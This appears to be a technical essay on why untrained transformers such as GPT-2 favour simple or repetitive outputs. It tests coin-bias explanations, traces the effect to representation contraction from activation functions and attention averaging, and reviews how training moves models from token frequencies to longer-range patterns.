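Goldblum and colleagues also estimated the probability that untrained networks would correctly predict the next symbol of a string from the symbols before it, and found that the networks could complete strings of low complexity. The average accuracy over all 1,024 strings must be exactly one half, because any opening of nine symbols can be followed by either 0 or 1, and the probabilities of the two endings add up to 1. Accuracy above one half on simple strings therefore requires accuracy below one half on complex ones.

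Pooled coins can also do this. If their biases are evenly spread, the probability of a tenth zero after nine zeros is 10/11, or 91 percent. With two-to-one coins it is 67 percent. Each coin's bias stays the same throughout, but most coins that produce nine zeros in a row favour zero, so looking only at strings that begin this way selects mostly those coins.

A population of coins completes constant strings well but alternating strings badly. After `010101010`, which has five zeros and four ones, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 45 percent with evenly spread biases and 44 percent with two-to-one coins, a little worse than guessing.

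The paper argues that untrained networks can already make good guesses in a world where simple sequences are common. If the coin model is right, they can do so only for sequences in which one symbol dominates, which is a much weaker advantage than a general preference for short programs would give them.

### What the alternating strings would show

The alternating strings are the best place to look for a difference, because the coin model limits how common they can be. A coin that gives 1 with probability p produces `0101010101` with probability (p × (1 − p))⁵. Since p × (1 − p) is at most 1/4, this probability is at most 1/1,024, and the average over any population of coins can't exceed that either. If untrained networks produced the alternating strings clearly more often than a fair coin does, no mix of fixed biases could explain it.

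The plots of Goldblum and colleagues contain this test. Only the two alternating strings have a period length of 2, so the point at complexity 2 shows their average, which can be compared with the level of the uniform distribution. The paper gives no number for this point. Its claim that low-complexity sequences have exponentially higher probability, taken at face value, covers the alternating strings and would contradict the coin model. But the paper's wording describes the trend, and the constant strings alone could produce a downward trend. A million strings are enough for a clear answer, since a uniform distribution would produce about 977 copies of each alternating string, give or take 31 by chance, and the two-to-one coins would produce about 542.

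A broader version of the test compares the alternating strings with irregular strings that have the same number of ones, such as `0001011011`. In any population of coins, all 252 strings with five zeros and five ones are equally probable, even after averaging over seeds. Any consistent advantage for the regular strings would therefore show that the order of the symbols affects the probabilities the networks assign. The comparison needs only the million original strings.

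*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) faced the same problem with networks that compute yes-or-no functions, whose outputs can be written as binary strings. One way to vary a string's complexity is to fill part of it with ones and the rest with zeros, then shuffle. Strings made this way are simple mainly when one symbol dominates. So for some experiments the paper instead repeated a short random string, which gives compressible but balanced strings. Tests of untrained language models need such strings for the same reason.

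*Neural Redshift* (2024) sampled sequences from untrained GPT-2, averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 of them, and traced a bias toward simple sequences to the components of the network. But a heavily biased coin also produces sequences with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, because long runs of one symbol compress well. A low average therefore doesn't show whether the networks repeat patterns or just overuse some tokens.

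### One network at a time

Even a clear result on the alternating strings would describe a population of untrained models. The yes-or-no networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* are hard to study any other way, because each set of weights gives only one function. To find out which functions are probable, the researchers drew 100 million sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. In an untrained language model, a single set of weights already gives a probability to every string.

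The average over seeds describes what to expect of a network before we choose its weights. It is the relevant quantity if we treat random initialization as a prior over models, as Goldblum and colleagues do. The behavior of individual networks also matters, because training starts from one particular set of weights, which may behave quite differently from the average.

The chain rule gives the exact probability of each of the 1,024 strings for a single network, so there is no need to sample. Doing this for a thousand seeds would mean scoring about a million strings, roughly as many as the original experiment generated. In each network, the experimenter would then compare the probability of a 0 after nine zeros with the probability of a 0 after nine ones. The two are equal if the network acts like a coin, and the first is higher if it tends to repeat what it has just written.

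A tendency to repeat the last symbol favours constant strings and penalises alternating ones, as the coins do for a different reason, so it is not a preference for simple strings in general. An experiment could detect a broader preference by comparing the probability of a 1 after `010101010` with its probability after jumbled openings that also have five zeros and four ones and end in 0. The openings need to be the same length because an untrained network's most probable token can change with the length of the input. If the alternating opening consistently raised the probability of a 1, in most seeds and not just on average, untrained networks would have at least a weak preference for continuing a pattern.

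## What in an untrained transformer makes its output repetitive?

An untrained GPT-2 probably repeats itself because its internal vectors point in similar directions whatever the input, so the same few tokens keep getting the highest scores. The activation functions start this alignment, and the attention layers strengthen it by averaging over the text so far. Greedy decoding then repeats these tokens endlessly, even though they score only slightly higher than the others, whereas text sampled from the same network looks random.

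Another, more general explanation covers almost any simple procedure that takes random numbers as input. It makes the repetition unsurprising but doesn't predict it.

### Common outputs have short descriptions

In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied how often each output of a fixed procedure appears when the inputs are random. For an untrained model with greedy decoding, the input is the starting weights, the procedure is the architecture and the decoding rule, and the output is the generated string.

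A program can run the procedure on every possible input and count how often each output appears. It can then use the counts to build a code in which an output x with probability P has a codeword of about 1 + log₂(1/P) bits. For example, an output that one input in eight produces gets a 4-bit codeword. The program and the codeword together describe x, so K(x) is at most the length of the codeword plus a constant for the program. The probability of x is therefore at most 2^(−K(x)+c), where c depends on the procedure but not on x. This means that only strings with short descriptions can be common.

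In practice, Dingle and colleagues replace K(x) with a measured complexity K̃(x), usually a version of Lempel-Ziv, and write the bound as 2^(−aK̃(x)−b). They estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity among them. They set b to zero or fit it to a small sample. The resulting bound lay close to the probabilities of the most common outputs at each level of complexity in systems as different as RNA folding and a model of financial trading.

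The argument works only for procedures with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can be more common than others. The procedure must also be nonlinear, and its description must be short compared with the outputs. It must not produce many strings like the digits of π, which have short programs that compressors fail to find. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet these conditions, with the weights as the input and the function that the network computes as the output.

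Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a preference for simple sequences, as that paper acknowledges. A fair coin satisfies the bound, since every string of n flips has probability 2^−n and no string has a complexity much above n. An untrained network that wrote perfectly random text would too.

The constant c also weakens the bound for language models. Even a terse program for GPT-2 and its random starting weights takes thousands of bits, while a string of 100 binary symbols has a complexity of little more than 100 bits. For such strings 2^(−K(x)+c) is far above 1, so the proven bound rules nothing out. The version with fitted a and b may still describe the data well, but as an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

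The argument also applies only to populations of networks, because it requires the procedure to be simple. Dingle and colleagues tested a procedure built from a 32-by-32 matrix of random numbers. Over half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but these common outputs were not especially simple, because the matrix contained so much arbitrary information. When they used a matrix with a short description, the common outputs were simple. If an experimenter fixes the weights of one untrained GPT-2 and varies only the prompt or the sampling, the weights become part of the procedure. The procedure is then no longer simple, so the theory gives no reason to expect simple output from that network.

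### How strong does the preference have to be?

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the preference for simplicity in the networks described earlier, which compute yes-or-no functions. Each function had seven yes-or-no inputs, so it is a table of 128 answers, and there are about 3 × 10^38 possible tables. With standard starting weights, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−complexity). The number of functions grows with complexity at about the same rate, so the networks' functions were spread almost evenly over all levels of complexity.

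The researchers could weaken this preference by changing the activation function, the curve that a network applies to each of its internal numbers. With tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, they raised the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but most of the functions the networks computed were now complex, because complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor. With ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the same change in the weights made hardly any difference.

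### Simple strings that stay rare

The bound limits how common a complex string can be, but it sets no minimum for a simple one. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) compares two folded shapes of an RNA molecule with 15 building blocks. Both shapes are symmetric and have the same measured complexity, but one is about 560 times as common as the other. The rare shape depends on isolated chemical bonds, which are hard to form.

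Such strings make up little of a procedure's output. The 2020 paper shows that all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound together have probability at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For outputs at least 10 bits below, that is at most about one draw in 512, ignoring the constant. A randomly drawn output is therefore usually near the bound, even though a simple string picked from a list may be far below it.

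In *Low Complexity, Low Probability Patterns and Consequences for Algorithmic Probability Applications*, a preprint without peer review, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) tested how often the simpler of two strings is the more probable one. For a finite state transducer, a very limited type of computer, the simpler string was more probable in 79 percent of pairs when random inputs had produced the strings, but in only 63 percent when the strings were sampled evenly from all possible outputs. Blind guessing would pick the more probable string 50 percent of the time.

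They also found that in three of the four systems they examined, strings with more switches between 0 and 1 tended to be rarer than equally complex strings with fewer switches. In a set of World Bank time series, `0000000011111111` was about a thousand times as common as `1111111011111111`, which has the same measured complexity. A steadily rising series produces the first string, while the second requires a single deep dip in a run of high values.

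Alternating strings would show whether untrained GPT-2 responds to patterns or merely favours one symbol. They are simple but switch at every step, so they could well be among the simple strings that a procedure rarely produces. The bound is compatible with GPT-2 producing them often or rarely. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* says that nobody has yet determined which systems will show the bias, so the answer for transformers has to come from examining their parts.

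### Replacing the parts of GPT-2

GPT-2 represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer mixes in information from earlier tokens by taking a weighted average of their vectors. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer handles each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies the activation function to every number and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Residual connections add each sublayer's input back to its output, and layer normalization rescales vectors so that their numbers have mean 0 and variance 1.

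*Neural Redshift* changed these parts one at a time. It reports the average Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 sequences, each made by giving a network with new random weights one random token and generating 100 more by greedy decoding. The Lempel-Ziv dictionary for 100 tokens has 13 entries if the tokens are all the same and 100 if they are all different. The paper rescales its complexity values to run from 0 to 1, so readers can tell which variant's output is simpler but not how repetitive any of it is.

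With its usual activation function, GELU, which is a smoothed version of ReLU, GPT-2 produced relatively simple output. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the output simpler still. Tanh, a sine wave and SELU, which lets through a limited amount of negative signal, made it more complex. A bell-shaped activation function gave simple output at first, but its complexity rose above that of most other variants when the researchers increased the scaling factor in the layer normalizations. Adding blocks widened the differences between activation functions. The curves for tanh, sine and SELU also had bumps that the researchers couldn't explain.

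The paper found a similar pattern in small MLPs with random weights and two inputs. The researchers evaluated each network on a 64 by 64 grid, which gives a picture of the function it computes. Virtually every ReLU network gave a smooth picture, at any depth and weight size. Doubling a ReLU's input only doubles its output, so larger weights change the function's scale but not its shape. Networks with tanh or sine gave increasingly intricate pictures as the weights or the depth grew.

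Residual connections and layer normalization pushed the networks toward simple functions. Gating, which multiplies internal signals by one another, pushed them toward complex ones. The number of neurons per layer made no difference. The researchers also built a network that adds up sine waves of all frequencies with random strengths, and its pictures looked like white noise. So random weights don't lead to simple functions in every architecture.

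These experiments show which parts matter for the repetition. The paper explains the effect by analogy, arguing that if the function from context to next token is smooth, similar contexts should lead to the same token. It doesn't trace how this happens inside GPT-2.

### Vectors that share a direction

Li and colleagues traced the favourite tokens of untrained networks to the vectors at the last position. In one test they gave a small GPT-2-type network 2,000 random sequences. Its favourite token scored highest 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token appeared in 2,000 uniformly random draws. The most frequent token in such draws typically appears two or three times. If it appeared twice, the favourite scored highest on 117 inputs, or 5.9 percent, about 2,900 times the rate expected if all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely. In the network with 1.2 billion weights,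 the favourite for one seed scored highest on 5.20 percent of 64-token inputs and 10.20 percent of 1,024-token inputs.

The network scores each token by taking the dot product of the last position's vector and that token's random vector. If the last-position vectors for different inputs pointed in unrelated directions, the highest-scoring token would change with almost every input. If they share a direction, the token whose vector lies closest to that direction gets a boost to its score on every input. In 76 of 100 untrained networks, the token that best matched the average direction was also the one the network chose most often.

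Cosine similarity measures how well two vectors align, and is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between a network's input token vectors starts near 0. Li and colleagues call the later rise in similarity "representation contraction" and attribute its start to the MLP sublayers.

One layer with random weights raises the cosine similarity of two unrelated (perpendicular) input vectors from 0 to about 0.32. The first random matrix turns each vector into a list of independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zeros, so the average product of corresponding entries in the two lists is positive. The average ReLU output is σ/√(2π) and the average squared output is σ²/2. The cosine similarity is the square of the first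 average divided by the second, which is (σ²/(2π))/(σ²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32. The second random matrix hardly changes the angle.

Each additional ReLU layer makes the vectors more similar. In a simplified network without residual connections or normalization, their similarity is 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. With tanh, positive and negative outputs balance, so their average is zero and the similarity stays at zero in every layer.

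The table gives the same ratio, the squared average divided by the average square, for the other activation functions in the GPT-2 experiment. It covers standard deviations of 2 and 0.55, the value Li and colleagues report for the inputs to GELU after layer normalization.

| Activation function | Similarity after one layer, σ = 0.55 | Similarity after one layer, σ = 2 | Complexity of untrained GPT-2's greedy output |
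|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.32 | lower than with GELU |
| GELU | 0.11 | 0.26 | relatively low |
| SELU | 0.01 | 0.02 | higher than with GELU |
| Tanh or sine | 0 | 0 | higher than with GELU |
| Bell curve, e^(−u²/2) | 0.97 | 0.60 | low, then rising with scale |

The ranking of activation functions fits the predictions quite well. Functions that leave unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular gave complex sequences, and ReLU gave simpler ones than GELU. For the bell curve, predicted similarity falls and measured complexity rises as the inputs grow.

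Contraction is probably not the only thing that determines how complex the sequences are. GELU's ratio rises with the size of the inputs, so if contraction were the only factor, a larger scale should make GPT-2's output more repetitive. But *Neural Redshift* reports that a larger scale generally raises complexity, and that it did so slightly with GELU in the paper's small networks.

Layer normalization matters for GELU because GELU is almost a straight line near zero, so it treats small positive and negative inputs nearly alike. Without normalization, the inputs would have a standard deviation of about 0.011, and the similarity after one layer would be below 0.0001. Residual connections slow the contraction because they carry each token's original vector forward.

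### Attention averages out the differences

An untrained attention sublayer attends almost equally to every token up to the current one, because its small random weights make all the attention scores close to zero. Its output is therefore roughly the average of the vectors so far. If those vectors have something in common, averaging keeps the common part and shrinks the rest.

Suppose every vector has length 1 and similarity ρ to every other vector, both within and between sequences. If we average T vectors from one sequence and T from another, the dot product of the two averages is still ρ, but the squared length of each average falls from 1 to ρ + (1 − ρ)/T. The new similarity is the dot product divided by this squared length. With ρ = 1/π, the value after one ReLU layer, the new similarity is T/(T + π − 1).

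The similarity is still 0.32 with a single token, but it rises to 0.88 with 16 tokens and 0.98 with 128. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the favourite token is the top prediction more often with longer inputs. In a simulation, they also measured a similarity of 0.98 after one ReLU layer and one averaging step, compared with 0.49 after two ReLU layers.

Real networks contract less, but the pattern is the same. The researchers fed random vectors, with the same spread as the token vectors, into three untrained 12-layer networks and compared the final vectors for different sequences. The average similarity was 0.46 in the full network, 0.25 in a network with only MLP sublayers, and 0.0001, indistinguishable from zero, in a network with only attention. The attention-only network also had no favourite tokens. Attention can't create a direction that all sequences share, but it strengthens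 one that the MLP sublayers have created.

With a similarity of 0.46, the favourite token wins about as often as it did in the experiments. The part of each vector along the shared direction is 0.68 times as long as the whole vector (the square root of 0.46), and the part that varies from input to input is 0.73 times as long. The favourite out of 50,000 tokens scores about 4.2 standard deviations above average along the shared direction, which adds 0.68 × 4.2, or 2.9, to its total score. The highest of the other scores is usually about 4.2, so the favourite wins when the varying part adds 1.3 or more, which happens on 3 or 4 percent of inputs. The measured shares in the small network were 2.6 to 6.75 percent.

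Attention also makes the vectors at different positions within a sequence more alike, which may matter more for repetition. Li and colleagues show that repeated averaging does this even without MLP sublayers. In their simplified model, the average similarity between positions after L layers is about 1 − (1/L²)(1 − 1/T), or roughly 0.9 after three layers and 0.99 after twelve. Neighbouring positions with nearly parallel vectors will tend to give the highest score to the same token. An attention-only network could therefore repeat one token within each text but favour a different token in each, and a test that records only the top token for many separate inputs would miss this repetition. The simplified model leaves out residual connections, so the effect should be weaker in a complete network.

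### Why LLaMA-2 networks hardly show it

In untrained networks with the LLaMA-2 design, the most frequently predicted token was predicted for only six to nine of 10,000 inputs. If all 32,000 of LLaMA-2's tokens were equally likely on each input, the most frequent would still typically be predicted four or five times. Li and colleagues count this as the same phenomenon because the excess is statistically significant, but in most of their runs the excess is only one to three predictions.

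They don't explain why the effect is so weak in LLaMA-2. The likely reason is gating. LLaMA-2's activation function is as lopsided as GELU, which by itself should produce a strong effect under their theory, but each MLP sublayer multiplies the function's output by a second list of numbers, which another random matrix computes from the same input. These multipliers are negative as often as they are positive and don't depend on the numbers they multiply. The products therefore average zero, and so does the predicted similarity between unrelated inputs, which leaves attention no similarity to strengthen.

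This agrees with the results for small networks in *Neural Redshift*, where gating made functions more complex. But the two designs also differ in other ways, including the type of normalization, so the comparison can't show whether gating is the cause. Adding a gate to GPT-2 and changing nothing else would test this.

GPT-2 and the LLaMA-2 networks also differ in a way that could affect repetition without affecting the count of favourite tokens. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to score them, while the LLaMA-2 networks have separate tables. Residual connections carry the last token's vector through to the end, where in GPT-2 it exactly matches its own entry in the scoring table and so raises that token's score. Every random input ends in a different token, so a different token's score rises each time and no fixed favourite shows up. During generation, however, this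 effect makes the network more likely to write the same token again.

### Sampling and greedy decoding from the same network

An untrained network's most likely token has a very small probability, which we can estimate from the starting weights that Li and colleagues describe. The final normalization leaves a vector of 768 numbers with variance 1, and the entries in the scoring table have a standard deviation of 0.02. The scores therefore follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √768, or 0.55. The highest of 50,000 scores is about 2.3 above average. After the softmax, the top token has a probability of about 0.00018, compared with 0.00002 if all tokens were equally likely.

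Text sampled from these probabilities looks like noise. The top token would appear about once in 5,600 draws, so most texts of 100 tokens wouldn't contain it. About 87 percent of such texts wouldn't contain any token twice, against 91 percent if all tokens were equally likely. (This ignores the bonus for repeating the last token.)

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, however small its lead, so the network repeats a token for as long as it remains the most likely. Trained models also loop under greedy decoding, but their probabilities are far from flat, so their loops need a separate explanation.

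Greedy decoding alone wouldn't produce loops this quickly. Suppose the next token depended only on the last one, and the random weights assigned each token a random successor from all 50,000. The text would eventually enter a cycle because the vocabulary is finite, but it would take about 280 steps on average to repeat a token. Only about one text in ten would do so within 100 tokens, the length used in *Neural Redshift*. If one token were the successor of 5 percent of all tokens, it would appear for the second time after about 40 steps on average, and the text would repeat from there.

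A real transformer uses the whole text, which could break a loop or preserve it. Attention layers average over the text, which suggests that loops usually persist. Each new token changes the average by a smaller fraction as the text grows, and if the text is already one token repeated, another copy changes it even less.

The sampling experiment of Goldblum and colleagues measured something in between, because it allowed only two arbitrary tokens. The difference between two tokens' scores has a standard deviation of 0.55 × √2, or 0.78, which corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to one. This is close to the coins with two-to-one odds that reproduced the gap of a third of a symbol in mean period length. The comparison is rough because it assumes the difference stays the same throughout a string. GPT-2 Medium and Large have longer vectors, which would give odds of about 2.5 and 2.8 to one, but the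 measured gap was the same in all three sizes.

Nobody seems to have compared sampling and greedy decoding on the same untrained networks. Li and colleagues recorded top tokens without generating text, and *Neural Redshift* used only greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature step by step would be a simple way to make the comparison. If the scores vary as widely as those of the 768-number network, the probability should stay spread over many tokens until the temperature falls to about 0.12. Below that, a handful of tokens would begin to hold most of the probability, and the sampled text should start to repeat.

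## How does training change the preference?

Training first makes a transformer far more repetitive, then less repetitive as it learns to use the context. The repetitive phase lasts tens of steps in a small network and hundreds in a large language model. Language models also learn the statistics of their training text roughly in order of complexity, starting with how common each token is. Training leaves only a faint trace of the preferences that came from the random starting weights.

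In each training step, the network processes a batch of text and the training algorithm computes the loss, which is the average surprise of the tokens that actually come next. The algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Repetition in the first fifty steps

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one-layer transformers on a task called moving-window sum. The input is 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The network has to copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For an input that begins 3, 9, 12, 5, the correct answer begins 3, 12, 4, 0.

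In correct answers, only about 6 percent of neighbouring numbers are the same on average. The first two never match, and later neighbours match only when two inputs two places apart are equal, which has a one in sixteen chance. Under greedy decoding, the untrained network also rarely repeated a number back to back, but within about 50 training steps, about 80 percent of neighbouring numbers in its output were the same.

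The loss barely moved during this time. The network soon got the first answer right because it only had to copy it, but it got the others wrong. Its final vectors at the other answer positions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so it kept choosing the same token.

The seventeen possible sums are almost equally common. Zero has a probability of 6.3 percent and every other number 5.9 percent. A network that has learned only these frequencies will repeat one number under greedy decoding if it has even a tiny preference for that number.

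The repetition faded as the network learned where to attend. Each answer depends on one or two inputs, and Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to those inputs. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, the share was already rising and repetition was falling, while the loss was still almost flat. The loss then dropped suddenly.

They then manipulated the attention to test whether it caused the other changes. When they multiplied the attention on the right inputs by 10 from the first step, the similarity between positions peaked only briefly, at about 0.6, and the network learned faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the repetition and the plateau. They also gave new networks the token vectors and attention weights of a trained one and trained only the rest. These networks learned quickly, without significant repetition. Copying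 the trained network's MLP instead did not remove the plateau.

### Do the repetitions come from the data?

A network might repeat itself because it learns the few repeats in its training data and exaggerates them. Gopalani and Hu tested this with a running-total task, in which each answer adds the next input to the previous answer. The inputs are never zero, so neighbouring answers always differ.

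Immediate repeats did not increase significantly at any point in training, so this kind of repetition seems to depend on the data. But early in training, the network used only a few different tokens in each output, and the similarity between positions still reached 0.8. An output with few different tokens has low Lempel-Ziv complexity, though its period can be as long as a random string's.

In another task, every correct answer is a copy of the first input. Here the loss fell without a noticeable plateau, and a single training step raised the average similarity between positions to about 0.5. Early in training, over 90 percent of the network's answers matched its first answer, even when that answer was wrong. The network therefore learned to repeat an answer before it learned to copy the first input.

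Gopalani and Hu conclude that repetitive sequences are easier to learn, which is likely why networks favour them early in training. This doesn't explain why a network moves toward repetition when repeating is wrong, and they leave open why the vectors align.

Part of the answer may be that a network that can't yet use its context can do no better than learn how often each token occurs. If the vectors at all positions are the same, the network must give the same probabilities everywhere. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, show that the best such prediction is the frequency of each token in the training data. They trained 48-layer transformers on web text, and the runs in which the vectors collapsed to a single direction got stuck near the loss that this prediction gives. Greedy decoding from such a network repeats the most common token.

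### Present at the start or produced by training?

Gopalani and Hu found the same phase in Pythia, a family of language models. The research group EleutherAI has published checkpoints for these models, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Gopalani and Hu gave the models 100 school science questions, had them generate eight tokens for each, and compared the final vectors at those eight positions. In models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. For many questions, the greedy output was a single token repeated, such as a line break. The similarities were much the same when the models sampled their tokens, so greedy loops did not cause the alignment.

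In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, to about 0.43 at step 600.

Gopalani and Hu describe repetition as a bias that comes from training, because their small networks did not show it before training. Li and colleagues found strong token preferences in networks that had never been trained. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different networks and measured different things.

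| Networks | What the researchers compared | Similarity before training | Early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, linear attention (Gopalani and Hu) | Answer positions within one sequence | low | about 0.95 |
| Pythia (Gopalani and Hu) | Eight generated positions within one text | 0.4–0.65 | above 0.9 |
| 12-layer GPT-2 type (Li and colleagues) | Last positions of different sequences | 0.46 | not measured |

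Depth is one reason for the low value in the first row. Wang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much an untrained attention sublayer raises the similarity between positions. With their starting weights, the increase is at most about 0.03, so similarity rises little in a single layer but can rise a lot over dozens. The increase also depends on where the network normalizes its vectors. In the original transformer design, called Post-Norm, the network rescales its vectors after every sublayer, and attention contributes the same share at every depth. In Pre-Norm designs such as GPT-2, the vectors grow from layer to layer, so attention's share shrinks and similarity rises more slowly.

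Gopalani and Hu mostly used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function. Its initial weights are small numbers of either sign, so it lacks the averaging that makes the vectors more similar in standard attention. The missing averaging explains the low starting value but not the later rise, because they report similar results for networks with softmax attention and for networks with several layers.

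The Pythia figures show both findings. A deep network's vectors start partly aligned, training quickly aligns them almost completely, and further training separates them again.

Repetition can also return much later. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), researchers trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, to imitate a teacher model on programming tasks. With one loss function, the model became severely repetitive while its loss kept falling. With a different one, they recorded no repetition.

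### Common tokens first, longer patterns later

The early phase fits a broader finding that networks learn simple statistics first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, showed that image classifiers first rely on statistics such as the average brightness of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels, and use more complex ones only later. They call this the distributional simplicity bias.

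For text, the equivalents of the statistics in the image experiments are n-gram frequencies, or how often each sequence of n tokens occurs. Unigrams are single tokens and bigrams are pairs. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that this equivalence is exact.

They then tested Pythia on artificial text. They made unigram text by drawing each token independently according to its frequency in Pythia's training data, and bigram text by drawing each token according to how often it follows the previous one. A model that has learned only token frequencies should do as well as possible on unigram text, but it should do worse after it learns grammar, because its predictions will then rely on structure that the text lacks.

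Pythia's loss on both kinds of artificial text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, reaching it first on the unigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000. After that, it fell again in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, meaning the models learned to work out from the text so far what kind of text it was. Their evidence is that, late in training, the largest model's loss fell from the beginning of each artificial text to its end, whereas early in training it was the same throughout.

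Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this to ordinary sentences and, beyond transformers, to Mamba and RWKV networks. Across 1,418 checkpoints of all three types, they compared the probabilities that the models gave to words with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5. The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the match with pairs, and so on. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in larger models.

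N-grams only cover neighbouring words. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studies dependencies between words anywhere in a text, grouped by how many words they involve at once. The researchers built transformers that can represent dependencies among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens, trained them on short children's stories, and used them to rewrite some of the stories. These "clones" keep only dependencies up to the given size. One clone from the 3-token model contains the phrase "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

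Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the original stories and tested it on the clones during training. Its loss on the 3-token clone hardly improved after about 10,000 steps, and its loss on the 9-token clone levelled off after about 30,000. Its loss on the 33-token clone was still falling at 100,000 steps. The results for a small GPT-type model followed the same order. The researchers consider the sampling method the main weakness, since the clones may retain traces of the stories they started from.

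Their analysis of a simplified two-layer network suggests why models learn dependencies between pairs of tokens before larger ones. The last layer can learn pairwise dependencies directly, but dependencies among three tokens also need the first layer, whose output is squared. If the first layer's weights are near zero, small changes to them have almost no effect on the prediction, so training hardly changes them. They grow only once the last layer has learned the pairwise dependencies, and only if the data contain larger ones.

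### Is "simple" the right word?

Common patterns and simple patterns are hard to separate in ordinary text. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, rather than simplicity itself, and that these patterns are simple because of nature or the way people collect data.

A model can learn some English constructions with a linear rule, which depends on the order of the words, or a hierarchical one, which depends on how the words group into phrases. Ahuja and colleagues argued in 2024 that transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is simpler. But *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that transformers learn the linear rule first, and that different training runs don't always end with the same rule. It attributes the model's preference to the training data.

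Models also don't always learn the more complex rule. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracks how OLMo-2 models of four sizes compare two entities during training. All four relied first on how frequent the entities are, then on their position in the text. The model with 13 billion weights then learned the correct method after about a trillion tokens, and the model with 32 billion learned it sooner. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights never learned it.

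### When does more data justify a more complex rule?

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict when a learner will give up a simple rule for a complex one. They use the principle of minimum description length, under which the best rule for a dataset is the one that gives the shortest description of the rule and the data together.

Suppose a rule takes L bits to describe and, given the rule, each label takes c more bits on average. Describing the rule and N labels then takes L + N × c bits. A simple rule has a small L and a large c, so its total is shorter when N is small. A complex but more accurate rule has the shorter total when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in c.

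In one experiment, small networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digits were coloured, and the colour matched the right answer in 75 percent of images. Under the colour rule, each label takes an average of 0.81 bits to encode, because the colour is wrong a quarter of the time. The digit's shape determines the answer completely, so under the shape rule the labels take no bits. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure), the switch to shape would come at 1,000 / 0.81, or about 1,230 images. If the colour were right only 60 percent of the time, each label would take 0.97 bits and the switch would come at about 1,030 images.

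More data can also make a network abandon a reliable rule. In a second experiment, the shape predicted the right answer only 85 percent of the time, and a column of pixels at the edge of the image contained one of 100 random patterns. A network that memorized all the patterns could combine them with the colour to get every answer right. The networks relied on shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but with more data they switched to the patterns, which would be useless on images from other sources.

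Marty and colleagues located each switch by shuffling one feature at a time among the test images and measuring how much accuracy fell. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

The researchers estimated L by training networks on more and more examples and adding up the extra loss before the networks had fully learned the rule. A rule is "simple" in this sense if a network learns it from few examples. The close agreement supports the trade-off between L and accuracy, but it doesn't show that rules with short programs have a low L.

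The theory has not been tested on language models, but it would predict the order that Belrose and colleagues found. By their figures, each byte of text takes 2.89 bits with token frequencies alone and 2.04 bits with bigram frequencies. Over a million bytes, the saving of 0.85 bits per byte would make up for a bigram rule being up to 850,000 bits longer. Language models mostly see new text at each step, so training for more steps also gives them more data.

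But Rende and colleagues found the same order in a transformer trained repeatedly on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The amount of data stayed fixed, so it can't have caused the shift to more complex dependencies. How the weights change during training must account for at least part of the order.

### What survives of the starting weights?

By the end of training, a network's predictions show very little of its initial preference for particular tokens. Michaelov and colleagues trained three types of network from six seeds each on the same text. From step 80 on, the probabilities that any two of these networks gave to words in ordinary sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the networks were of different types.

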